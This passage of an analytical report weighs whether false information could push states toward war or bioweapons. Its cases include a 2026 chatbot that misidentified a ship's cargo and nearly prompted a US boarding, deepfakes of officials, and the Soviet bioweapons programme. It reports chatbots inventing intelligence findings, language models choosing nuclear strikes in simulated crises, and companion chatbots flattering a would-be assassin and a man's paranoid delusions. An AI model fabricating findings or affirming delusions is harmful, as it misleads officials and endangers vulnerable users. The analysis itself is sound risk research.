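All of this rests on anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every part. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said military aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

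The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the cargo list originated, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account is credible because several people described the same event, but it remains unconfirmed.

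It is hard to say how much of the mistake was due to AI, because American intelligence had made a very similar one in 1993. The United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

In 2026, AI probably sped up the analysis and made its conclusion look trustworthy. An analyst comparing a cargo list with intercepted signals by hand needs time, which gives colleagues a chance to object. The chatbot did the comparison, and the second use of AI put its conclusion in the format that officers were used to trusting. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source told CNN. Lillis and Cohen also report that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. One source said that chatbots had invented findings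 elsewhere in the intelligence agencies too.

Boarding the ship would have led to war only if China had responded with force and the two governments had kept fighting after the Americans discovered their mistake. China protested furiously after the Belgrade bombing but did not respond with force, and the United States apologised and paid compensation. China also did not respond with force in 2001, when a Chinese pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane near Hainan.

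A boarding in 2026 might have been more dangerous, because American forces were already fighting in the region and the crew might have resisted. But the claim that the report almost started a war is one person's guess about how China would have reacted. The incident is fairly good evidence that an AI system's mistake can bring a military close to using force, but much weaker evidence that such a mistake can start a war between great powers.

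### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

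Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes Petrov as relying more on instinct than on formal protocol. But he may not have been the last safeguard. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have launched on satellite data alone.

Petrov has become the model for the "human in the loop", the person who makes the final decision on using a weapon. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that the case of the Chinese ship shows the limits of human control as a safeguard. Petrov knew that a machine had produced the warning and knew the machine's weaknesses. The officers who prepared to board the ship apparently thought they were acting on an ordinary intelligence report, so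 they had no particular reason to doubt it.

Herbert Lin, the security researcher who wrote the *Bulletin* article on AI and nuclear escalation, had raised this problem a few months earlier in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). In these slides for a conference of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, he asked what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. An agreement on who decides to launch does not cover the information that person relies on.

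### Impersonating an official

In 2008 a hoax phone call led Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, to put its air force on high alert. On 28 November, while gunmen were still fighting Indian forces in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, eventually reached the real Mukherjee, who said that India was not about to attack. The hoaxer had no help from AI, which can now imitate an official's voice from a short recording.

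The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, which revealed the hoax, reported that Zardari's staff had skipped some of their usual checks because of the crisis. Pakistan's government insisted the call had come from a number at India's foreign ministry. *Dawn* later named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had a smuggled mobile phone in a Pakistani prison.

According to Rice's memoirs, however, Mukherjee explained that Pakistan's foreign minister had misunderstood some stern words in a real conversation, so the hoax may have been only part of the reason for Pakistan's alarm. Either way, Pakistan raised its alert but did not attack. The alert was still dangerous, because India could have mistaken it for preparations to strike first.

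Impostors have since used AI to try to deceive senior American officials and foreign ministers. In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The impostor asked questions such as whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found the questions odd and ended the call. In 2025, someone imitating the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials said these attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

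These impostors seem to have wanted information or embarrassing quotations, so their failure is weak evidence that a fake threat of war at three in the morning would also fail. But AI probably adds only modestly to the risk, because human mimics can already get through. In 2023, two Russian pranksters had a long phone conversation with Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, by pretending to be an African leader. AI mainly increases the number of people who can try, because voice-cloning software is easier to find than a good mimic. AI may also matter more when the victim knows the real person's voice well.

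An easy defence is to hang up and call back on a number known to be genuine. India and Pakistan have a hotline between senior officers for purposes like this. The defence fails if the real official does not answer. Rice recalled that she could not reach Mukherjee at first and found his silence alarming.

### Fabrications that spread in public

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. False stories spread on both sides. Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. An AI-altered video, in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit losing two fighter jets, drew hundreds of thousands of views. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in parliament by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper.

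Nobody appears to have traced a military decision in those four days to any of this material. India first struck in response to a real massacre, and both sides then responded to missiles, drones and air raids that their own forces could observe. False reports of victory might have made it harder for either government to stop fighting, since the public in each country thought its side was winning. Both governments still accepted a ceasefire on 10 May.

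AI Frontiers states that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-made images and promoted them online. But a politician may share a flattering image without believing it, and sharing it does not show that a fake has led anyone to order an attack. Showing that fakes affect decisions about war would require evidence of an order that a leader would not have given otherwise.

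The nearest case is from December 2016, when a website published an invented quotation in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to a man who had left that job seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry said the quotation was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

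In 2016, a crude fake drew a public nuclear warning from a Pakistani minister who could have checked it with one phone call. There is no sign that Pakistan moved any weapons or that Israel feared it would. The two countries are thousands of kilometres apart and were not in a crisis. Geipel (2025) uses the term "designed crises" for exaggerated or fabricated situations that compel a government to respond. The 2016 fake produced a response but no crisis. A similar fake quotation attributed to an Indian minister in May 2025 would have been much more dangerous.

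An article from the Irregular Warfare Center argues that South Asia has no margin for error left, because India and Pakistan share a contested border and have already been through four wars and at least three nuclear crises. That history has also given both governments a lot of practice at distinguishing each other's propaganda from real preparations for war.

### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

Governments can also fabricate a threat to justify an action they may want to take. On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing to set off a dirty bomb. Polina Sinovets sees the claim as a prepared excuse for using a nuclear weapon. The title of Sinovets's article says the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia.

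Other governments checked the story quickly. The United States, Britain and France jointly rejected it. Slovenia pointed out that a photograph Russia had published as evidence was years old and came from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency. Ukraine invited international inspectors, who visited three sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Sinovets says the campaign included deepfakes, but at least the old photograph needed no AI.

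Neither Putin nor Western leaders believed the story, so exposing it could take away a public excuse but could not correct a mistaken belief. If Putin had decided to use a nuclear weapon, he could probably have gone ahead with a discredited excuse, much as the invasion of Iraq went ahead after inspectors exposed the Niger documents as forgeries. The episode is therefore an example of leaders using falsehoods, and it gives little support to the idea that forgers can trick leaders into attacking.

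### Lin's three scenarios

Lin thinks that AI could make such tricks work. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists the three hypothetical crises in his article as one over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that leads to a crisis in Europe. According to Drollette, AI in these scenarios shapes what people perceive, contaminates intelligence, and disrupts the signals that nuclear-armed countries use to show their intentions.

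These are plausible settings for false information to trigger an attack. Around Taiwan, rival ships and aircraft operate close together, so a false report of a collision or a shot would be easy to believe. North Korea has few ways to check what its enemies are doing, and its leader has reason to fear that a war would begin with an attempt to kill him. Military exercises involve many of the same movements as preparations for an attack.

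The NATO exercise scenario also has a precedent. In November 1983, less than two months after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the possibility that the exercise was cover for a real attack. If they already half believed it was, a forged order or a faked recording of a NATO commander might have convinced them.

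Scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible, but they are poor evidence that it is likely, because the writer decides whether the analyst notices the forgery, whether the hotline works and whether the president waits until morning to respond.

Lin also makes a more general argument about overload. In a passage in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he warns of fabricated eyewitness accounts, manipulated satellite data and other plausible false leads, each of which analysts have to treat as potentially meaningful. Suppose a team receives 50 genuine reports a day and has time to check them all. If a forger adds 450 equally plausible fakes, the team can check, on average, only a tenth of the genuine reports. It may miss a real warning, or pass on a false one it has not had time to examine.

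The passage also says that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. It gives no example, and the Chinese ship is the only well-documented case that comes close. That case involved one wrong answer from a chatbot, which an overloaded analyst might have welcomed, rather than a flood of fakes sent to analysts.

### Accurate information and bad decisions

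In October 2026, Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that the limits of human feeling and attention could lead leaders to make disastrous decisions even if all their information were true. Slovic uses the term *psychic numbing* to describe how people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so that a million deaths may feel little worse than a hundred thousand.

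Their evidence comes from an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, dropping a nuclear weapon on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Among participants told that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent did, so a death toll twenty times as high reduced support by only about an eighth.

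The participants then saw both nuclear options together. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40 per cent. The smaller strike apparently looked moderate beside the larger one. An official or an AI system could therefore make a nuclear strike more likely by giving a president a longer list of options, even if every figure in it is accurate.

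Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as preparation for something worse. They expect such warnings to arrive faster than people can process them.

The experiment supports the claim about numbing better than the claim about AI. The participants were ordinary adults who had no responsibility for the outcome, were under no time pressure, and read a short description instead of many reports. The published figures don't show that overload makes numbing worse. The idea is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving some participants ten times as much to read and half as long to read it.

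Time pressure is increasing for other reasons. According to an AI Frontiers article, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors, could reduce that to less than ten. The article also notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials discarded some very dangerous options during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because they had days to discuss them. With only minutes to decide, leaders might not detect a forgery that a day of scrutiny would expose.

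### AI and early warning

Erin Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause a false alarm. A deepfake might convince a leader that an enemy's first strike was under way, or an AI-based intelligence system might wrongly report that an enemy was mobilising or attacking with a dirty bomb. Dumbacher wants humans to keep control of early-warning systems until engineers can stop AI from inventing facts and stop adversaries from deceiving it.

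The deepfakes in the article show that people are willing to forge wartime statements by national leaders. In a fake video from March 2022, Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In a fake broadcast in 2023, Putin appeared to announce a full mobilisation. Neither fake had any known military effect, perhaps because both men could deny them almost at once.

A deepfake would also be unlikely to deceive an early-warning system, because satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track objects in flight, and an online video affects neither. It could only change how people interpret an ambiguous signal. An officer who has just watched what looks like an enemy president declaring war may be less ready than Petrov was to assume that the satellites are wrong.

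AI inside the warning system is a more direct danger, but experts disagree about how its risks compare with its benefits. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, Dumbacher thinks automation in this area brings more risk than benefit. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that early-warning systems already use some automation and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information leaders receive.

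The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on whether AI leaves the warning sources independent. The United States looks for confirmation of a missile attack from two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar. If each wrongly reported an attack once in a thousand tests, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together only once in a million tests. If a single AI system interpreted the data from both, a flaw that made it misread both at once could raise that rate to as much as one in a thousand. AI that examines each source separately, or looks for reasons to doubt an alarm, would not create this problem.

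### Whether the safeguards will hold

Sceptics can point out that someone discovered the truth in time in all the famous near misses:

| Case | False information | How far it went | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | A training program that simulated a Soviet attack ran on live warning computers | Fighter jets took off | Satellites and radar showed no missiles |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Satellites reported five American missiles | Alarm at the warning centre | Petrov judged it false |
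| Pakistan, 2008 | A hoaxer posed as India's foreign minister | Air force on high alert | Rice contacted the real minister |
| Pakistan, 2016 | An invented Israeli nuclear threat | A public nuclear warning | Israel denied the quotation |
| United States, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo | Troops preparing to board | Officials examined the report |

The variety of safeguards in the table gives some reason for confidence. Machines, diplomats and a suspicious officer all caught errors, and a forger would find it hard to defeat every kind of check at once. Most of these errors also became easier to detect as governments got closer to acting on them, since more people were looking.

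But five successes in a row are weak evidence of how often checks fail. If they failed 45 per cent of the time, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of five successes. These cases are also not a fair sample, because a list of near misses by definition leaves out failures, such as the air strikes of 1964 and the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade. A failure that led to a full nuclear war might have left nobody to draw up the list. The list also undercounts successes, because it omits false reports that a junior analyst threw away without telling anyone.

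Failures in smaller military decisions provide some evidence, because people survive to investigate them. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that some of its computer systems did not communicate with each other.

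In the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American fighter jets and hit one of them. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer noticed that a supposed enemy missile was marked as a friendly aircraft, and someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us."

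These failures show that cross-checks can break down even in a rich and experienced military. A ship's crew that thinks a missile is approaching has only seconds to react, but a decision to go to war involves more people and usually more time, so these cases don't show how often cross-checks would fail in such a decision.

AI could also make people less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline to. The questions were chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined. Participants gave correct answers about one-third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them more careful, but they still declined far less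 often than people without AI.

Petrov made his decision in 1983 partly because he would not treat an uncertain signal as knowledge. These experiments suggest that people are less likely to show that caution when an AI gives them a fluent answer. Real systems are right much more often than the one in the experiments, and trained officers may be harder to mislead. But an officer who has seen a system give good answers for a year might be even less inclined to doubt it when it is wrong.

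### Evidence from wargames

Real nuclear crises are rare, so researchers often study them through wargames, in which people play the leaders. The results are somewhat reassuring when players know that their information may be unreliable. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that an enemy might be able to hack their nuclear command systems, but the uncertainty gave them no immediate reason to strike first with nuclear weapons.

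The teams that believed they could hack the enemy were more worrying, because overconfidence in this ability encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Fear of being hacked also led some players to delegate or automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, which could cause an accidental war.

If the same pattern holds for false information, a forgery that convinces a government may be more dangerous than one that confuses it. Floods of public fakes mostly create confusion, and a confused government can wait before acting. A report like the one on the Chinese ship creates certainty because it contains a definite claim and arrives through a trusted channel. This is only an inference, since the game tested hacking rather than forgeries.

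Schneider has also run games about AI and escalation. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes one in which a player advises China's president during a crisis over Taiwan. Many foreign ships and aircraft are nearby, and their intentions are unclear. Such games can show what players worry about and which options they consider. They are less useful for estimating how often a real government would attack, because players know nobody will die.

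AI Frontiers describes a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders and turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This would matter a great deal if governments let language models make such decisions, but it does not show how a human leader would react to a forged report. Such games might still affect human decisions indirectly if planners learn from them. The Irregular Warfare Center's article suggests that planners whose AI recommends striking first in six out of ten simulations may let that number influence how they assess a real threat. This worry is reasonable, but no study of real planners has yet confirmed it.

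A better test would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis and randomly select some teams to receive a forged report as well. Researchers could vary whether the forgery arrived through an intelligence report, a phone call or social media, and whether the teams had ten minutes or ten hours to respond. They would measure how many teams detected the forgery and how many used force because of it. Giving a third set of teams a forgery made without AI would help isolate the marginal effect of AI.

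### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records on the Chinese ship incident would be timestamped copies of the chatbot's log, the finished report and the military's orders. The log would show whether the analyst asked a leading question or ignored a warning in the answer. The orders would show how close troops came to boarding. Chinese records could show whether anyone in Beijing knew of the plan and what China would have done, but they are unlikely to become public soon.

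For the fighting of May 2025, researchers would need the briefings that Indian and Pakistani leaders received before each decision. If a briefing included a fabricated claim and the leaders then ordered a strike they had earlier rejected, that would be good evidence that false information can trigger an attack. Finding that analysts had removed the fakes before the briefings would be good evidence that the safeguards work. Pakistan's phone records and alert orders from November 2008 could show whether its air force went on alert before or after the hoax call.

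Governments can test how well their checks catch false information now, without waiting for historical research. An intelligence agency could insert harmless, secretly marked forgeries into its own exercises, some made with AI and some without, and count how many of each reach the people who would order an attack.

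## Whether false beliefs lead people or states to make biological weapons

In the invented story of the forged laboratory records, officials start a secret weapons programme because they think a rival already has one. Real governments have acted on similar mistakes, but in the best-documented case, officials had so many other reasons to build the weapons that they would probably have built them anyway. Individuals and small groups rarely want to cause a pandemic, and those who have wanted to kill on that scale have so far lacked the skill.

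### Fear of a rival's programme

A government that suspects a rival of making biological weapons has trouble checking whether the suspicion is true. Vaccine researchers use many of the same machines and skills as weapons researchers, and the buildings can look alike. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans these weapons but assigns no one to inspect laboratories. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed the inspections Britain had proposed. A falsely accused country therefore has no agreed way to clear itself, and a guilty country would make the same denials.

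A government that fears another state's biological weapons can stockpile vaccines or threaten to retaliate by other means instead of building its own. A secret biological weapon is also a poor deterrent, because the enemy doesn't know it exists. A false belief that an enemy has biological weapons is therefore most likely to lead to a programme where some officials already want one.

A false belief may have helped to start Britain's biological weapons programme before the Second World War. In 1934 the journalist Henry Wickham Steed published what he said were secret German papers about testing the spread of bacteria in the Paris Metro. Historians doubt that the papers were genuine, but the story helped to interest British officials in the subject. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the British programme to 1937 and finds that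 Germany had no offensive programme. Fear of Germany also helped to launch the American programme during the war, but it wasn't the only cause. Japan did have a large programme, and a country fighting Nazi Germany had good reason to prepare for biological attack.

### An American deception that may have backfired

From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, according to Leitenberg. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of America's offensive biological weapons programme, and the military then destroyed its stocks. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent falsely told Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing the programme.

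In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a former intelligence analyst, identifies the agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the Americans. He raises the possibility that the deception backfired, because the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme at about the same time.

Most of the American government knew nothing about the deception. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) suggest that it came to light because someone who had attended an FBI briefing alerted the National Security Council. The deception ended by mid-1971. Zilinskas dates the Soviet decision to expand its biological weapons programme to between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg dates the approval to the end of 1971, so the false reports came early enough to influence it. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities and became the largest in history.

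Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose 2012 book is the fullest history of the Soviet programme, called the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim from the book, that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

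Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. Both claims could be true, since false reports might have increased the work on one disease without causing the whole programme.

Leitenberg's case rests mostly on sources that don't mention the American disinformation. Soviet Communist Party documents that researchers obtained in 2006 never refer to it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. According to the Maryland slides, no informant had ever heard of the operation, and no surviving account of the 1971 memorandum proposing the expansion mentions it. This is somewhat better evidence, but Zilinskas notes that the scientists who later talked lacked the clearance to know how the leadership had made its decisions, and few people would have known about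 reports from a prized spy.

### Why the Soviet Union might have done it anyway

The Soviet Union started its first biological weapons programme in 1928, when hardly any other country had one, so its leaders did not need a rival's programme, real or imagined, to begin. Garthoff found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that ordered preparations to match American chemical and biological work. The United States did have a large programme at the time.

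Zilinskas credits much of the later expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. For decades the government had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the leadership would never pay for new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win support for the programme.

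Ovchinnikov's main ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought the programme was useless now that the country had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's decision to abandon biological weapons may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably replied that the Americans were lying and had moved the work to companies and universities. The doubters would have found it hard to dispute false intelligence that supported this claim. If the American deception mattered, it may have been because it helped Smirnov's side win the argument within the Soviet military.

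The deception could also have discouraged expansion. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Soviet leaders saw the Convention as a chance to gain a monopoly on biological weapons. That motive makes sense only if they believed the Americans had stopped making them. A leader who believed the false reports would have had a reason to keep up with the United States, but no hope of a monopoly. Officials may have differed on whether the reports were true, and some may not have cared.

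Soviet officials could also have reached the same false belief without the FBI's help. In 1970 an American military journal published an article about the possibility of weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would usually have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers read it that way. Soviet officials weren't persuaded otherwise when their health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972. He complained that the visit was superficial.

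The belief, or at least the claim, lasted for decades. Former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had regularly briefed them on a supposed American programme. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry, reported on the Soviet programme to Mikhail Gorbachev in a memo that the National Security Archive has published in translation. According to the Maryland slides, Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same.

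The American deception was probably not necessary for the Soviet expansion, though it may have enlarged parts of it. To settle the question, historians would need the 1971 memorandum and the intelligence reports that Soviet generals read in 1970 and 1971, all of which are in closed Russian archives.

The programme did not cause a pandemic, but in 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. Other parts of the programme worked on contagious diseases, and a similar accident with one of those could have been far worse.

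### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia began claiming that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories studied human and animal diseases, and many had received American support through a programme that began as a way to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. Some of Russia's claims were bizarre, including one about using migrating birds to spread disease. The United Nations' head of disarmament told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

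Russia then used the Convention's complaint procedures to call a formal meeting of member states, which took place in Geneva in August and September 2022. The United States and Ukraine rejected the accusations and explained what the laboratories did. The meeting could reach conclusions only by consensus, so it neither upheld nor dismissed Russia's claims.

Russia next asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, the first time any country had used the Convention's provision for such requests. The proposal failed on 2 November, when Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

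The Soviet Union had made similar accusations for decades, most famously during the Korean War. According to the Maryland slides, Soviet Communist Party documents from 1953 describe the Korean accusations as fraudulent. Russia did not need AI to revive the tactic in 2022 because it could spread the accusations through diplomats, generals and state television.

There is no public sign that the claims led any government to start a biological weapons programme. Most members of the Security Council did not support an investigation. The World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous samples, but it did so because fighting might damage the laboratories and release the samples.

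The claims may have had more effect inside Russia. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that satellite images showed major construction since 2022 at Sergiyev Posad, a military laboratory near Moscow that had belonged to the Soviet programme. Russian officials say they need to defend their country against biological attack, and a supposed American threat next door gives them an argument for more money. But Russia may have planned the expansion before the war, and satellite images can't show whether the work inside is defensive.

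Russian leaders could also come to believe the story themselves. Leitenberg reports that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body. In a government like that, a lie invented for foreigners can end up in a leader's briefing. AI could make this more likely by producing supporting documents in bulk, though nobody has recorded a case.

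### Aum Shinrikyo

States that want biological weapons can hire scientists and build laboratories. Private groups have found this much harder. The best-studied example is the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and several trained scientists.

Shoko Asahara started the group in the 1980s as a yoga school. Its most committed members cut themselves off from their families, handed over their property and went through exhausting training that left them dependent on Asahara. He taught that a war would soon end the world, and that killing people could benefit their souls. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost badly. Asahara blamed electoral fraud, and within months the group was trying to make biological weapons. It later claimed that American aircraft were attacking it with poison gas.

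False beliefs let members of Aum Shinrikyo see murder as both a kindness and self-defence. But Shoko Asahara, the group's leader, took years to instil those beliefs, in a closed community where he controlled much of what people heard. Most members never knew about the weapons. Persuading thousands of people to join gave Asahara money and a large group from which to choose the few who would help him kill.

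Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread disease, but as far as investigators could tell, nobody fell ill. Outsiders learned of these attacks only after the police moved against the group in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, concluded in 2011 that the group had lacked practical knowledge that its scientists could not get from books. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people and injuring thousands when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

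Aum Shinrikyo wanted to make biological weapons but lacked the ability. If AI had given its scientists the knowledge they lacked, that would have been a direct pathway. On an indirect pathway, AI would have to take on more of the role of Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, in persuading people to make such weapons, and a chatbot usually has far less control over a person's life than he had over his followers' lives.

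### How many people want mass death

Very few violent people share Aum's aims. Most terrorists want something from the survivors, such as a change of government or public support for their cause, and a pandemic would kill their own people too. Derrick Tin, Pardis Sabeti and Gregory Ciottone counted 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents worldwide between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one attack in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning to keep voters away from a local election.

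In 1972 Chicago police arrested two students who had planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with a chosen few. In May 2025 a man who thought it was wrong to bring people into existence bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said he had used an AI chatbot to look up information about explosives. That was direct help with the attack, and there is no evidence that he got his beliefs from the chatbot.

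Nobody has a reliable count of people who want mass death for its own sake. Records of attacks and arrests omit people who kept the wish to themselves or gave up, and police often can't establish what a dead attacker wanted. Even so, there are few known cases over half a century.

People who already have the skills to make a pandemic virus seem to want to even less often. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2022 that about 30,000 people could make one. If one in 10,000 of them tried each year, there would be about three attempts a year. There is no public record of any, although Aum's history shows that a failed attempt can go unnoticed.

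People with the skills to make biological weapons do sometimes kill. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before trial and some experts doubt his guilt. Even if he sent them, he was not trying to kill millions.

### Chatbots and violent beliefs

There is some evidence that chatbots have encouraged people who went on to commit or attempt murder. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. But before he started using the chatbot, Chail wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India and had applied for jobs that might bring him close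 to the royal family.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. For months, ChatGPT had agreed with many of his delusions, including his suspicion that his mother had tried to poison him. His mental health problems had begun years earlier.

In both cases the chatbot probably reinforced a belief that the man already held or was likely to develop anyway. Showing that it caused the violence would require evidence that he would not have acted without it. A few shocking cases can't provide that evidence, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and some of them would commit murder in any year even without them.

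Reinforcement could still matter, since many people with violent beliefs never act on them and a little encouragement might lead a few of them to act. But neither man wanted to kill millions of people, and a delusional person may struggle to complete a long scientific project. Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs, as the conspiracy experiments showed, and a company that notices a threat can warn the police.

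### Intention against ability

One argument that persuasion matters little is that very few people want to cause a pandemic and almost none of them could, so making a few more people willing would barely raise the risk. The counterargument is that AI may soon make the ability common, and then every additional willing person would matter.

A simple calculation shows how far both arguments are right. Suppose W people are willing to cause a pandemic, and each has a chance a of succeeding in a given year. If they act independently and a is small, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 − e^(−Wa). The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if AI persuasion raises W from 100 to 110:

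| Each willing person's yearly chance of success | Chance of a pandemic with 100 willing people | With 110 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 67% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.01 |

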